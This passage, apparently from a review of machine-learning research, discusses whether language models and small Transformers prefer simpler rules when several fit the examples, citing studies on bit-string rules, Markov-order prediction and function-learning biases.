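In the prompt version of the counting task that Kharitonov and Chaabouni proposed, the model still trains on the ambiguous example. A stricter test would put that example in the prompt too, without updating the weights. Nobody appears to have published such a test on the four original tasks, but a closely related one exists.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave GPT-4 examples that each paired a string of bits with a one-bit answer. Two rules fitted all the examples. The simple rule copies the first bit, and the complex rule takes a majority vote of the second, fourth and fifth bits. On new strings, GPT-4 consistently followed the simple rule.

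Copying one bit is simpler than a vote of three by almost any standard. It takes a shorter program, and its average sensitivity is 1, compared with 1.5 for the vote. But copying is also very common in text, and the first position is easy to notice. With only one pair of rules tested, the result could reflect a preference for simplicity, for copying, or for first positions. Testing a rule that copies the third bit against a vote that includes the first would help to distinguish these explanations.

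Deora and colleagues also trained Transformers from scratch on two kinds of random sequences. In the first kind, the probabilities for each symbol depend only on the symbol before it. In the second, they depend on the previous three. Any sequence of the first kind also fits the second description, with the two earlier symbols making no difference. On new sequences, the trained networks predicted from the last symbol alone when the sequence was of the first kind and from the last three when it was of the second.

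Bayes' rule accounts for this without a separate penalty for complexity. With three possible symbols, the first kind of process has 6 adjustable probabilities and the second has 54. The second kind spreads its probability over many more possible sequences, so it gives less to any sequence that the first kind explains well. However, half of the training sequences came from the simpler kind, so these networks were trained extensively to recognise it. A network trained on one ambiguous example has had no such training, so the result is weak evidence of what it would do.

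Prompt experiments from 2023, described in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), found two preferences that have no obvious connection with simplicity. When a prompt's examples fitted more than one feature of the text, GPT models relied on some features more than others, for instance, more on sentiment than on particular words. GPT-3 also favoured functions whose output rises with the input, though examples in the prompt could shift this bias. On the puzzle f(3) = 6, this bias would count against the constant rule, but it would not decide between adding and doubling.

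Language models also do not reliably find the simplest explanation when asked to state one. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), models had to propose hypotheses to explain observations about categories arranged in a tree. Eight worked examples with trees of the same height improved the hypotheses for trees three and four levels high, but eight examples with one-level trees and a single hypothesis each brought no significant improvement.
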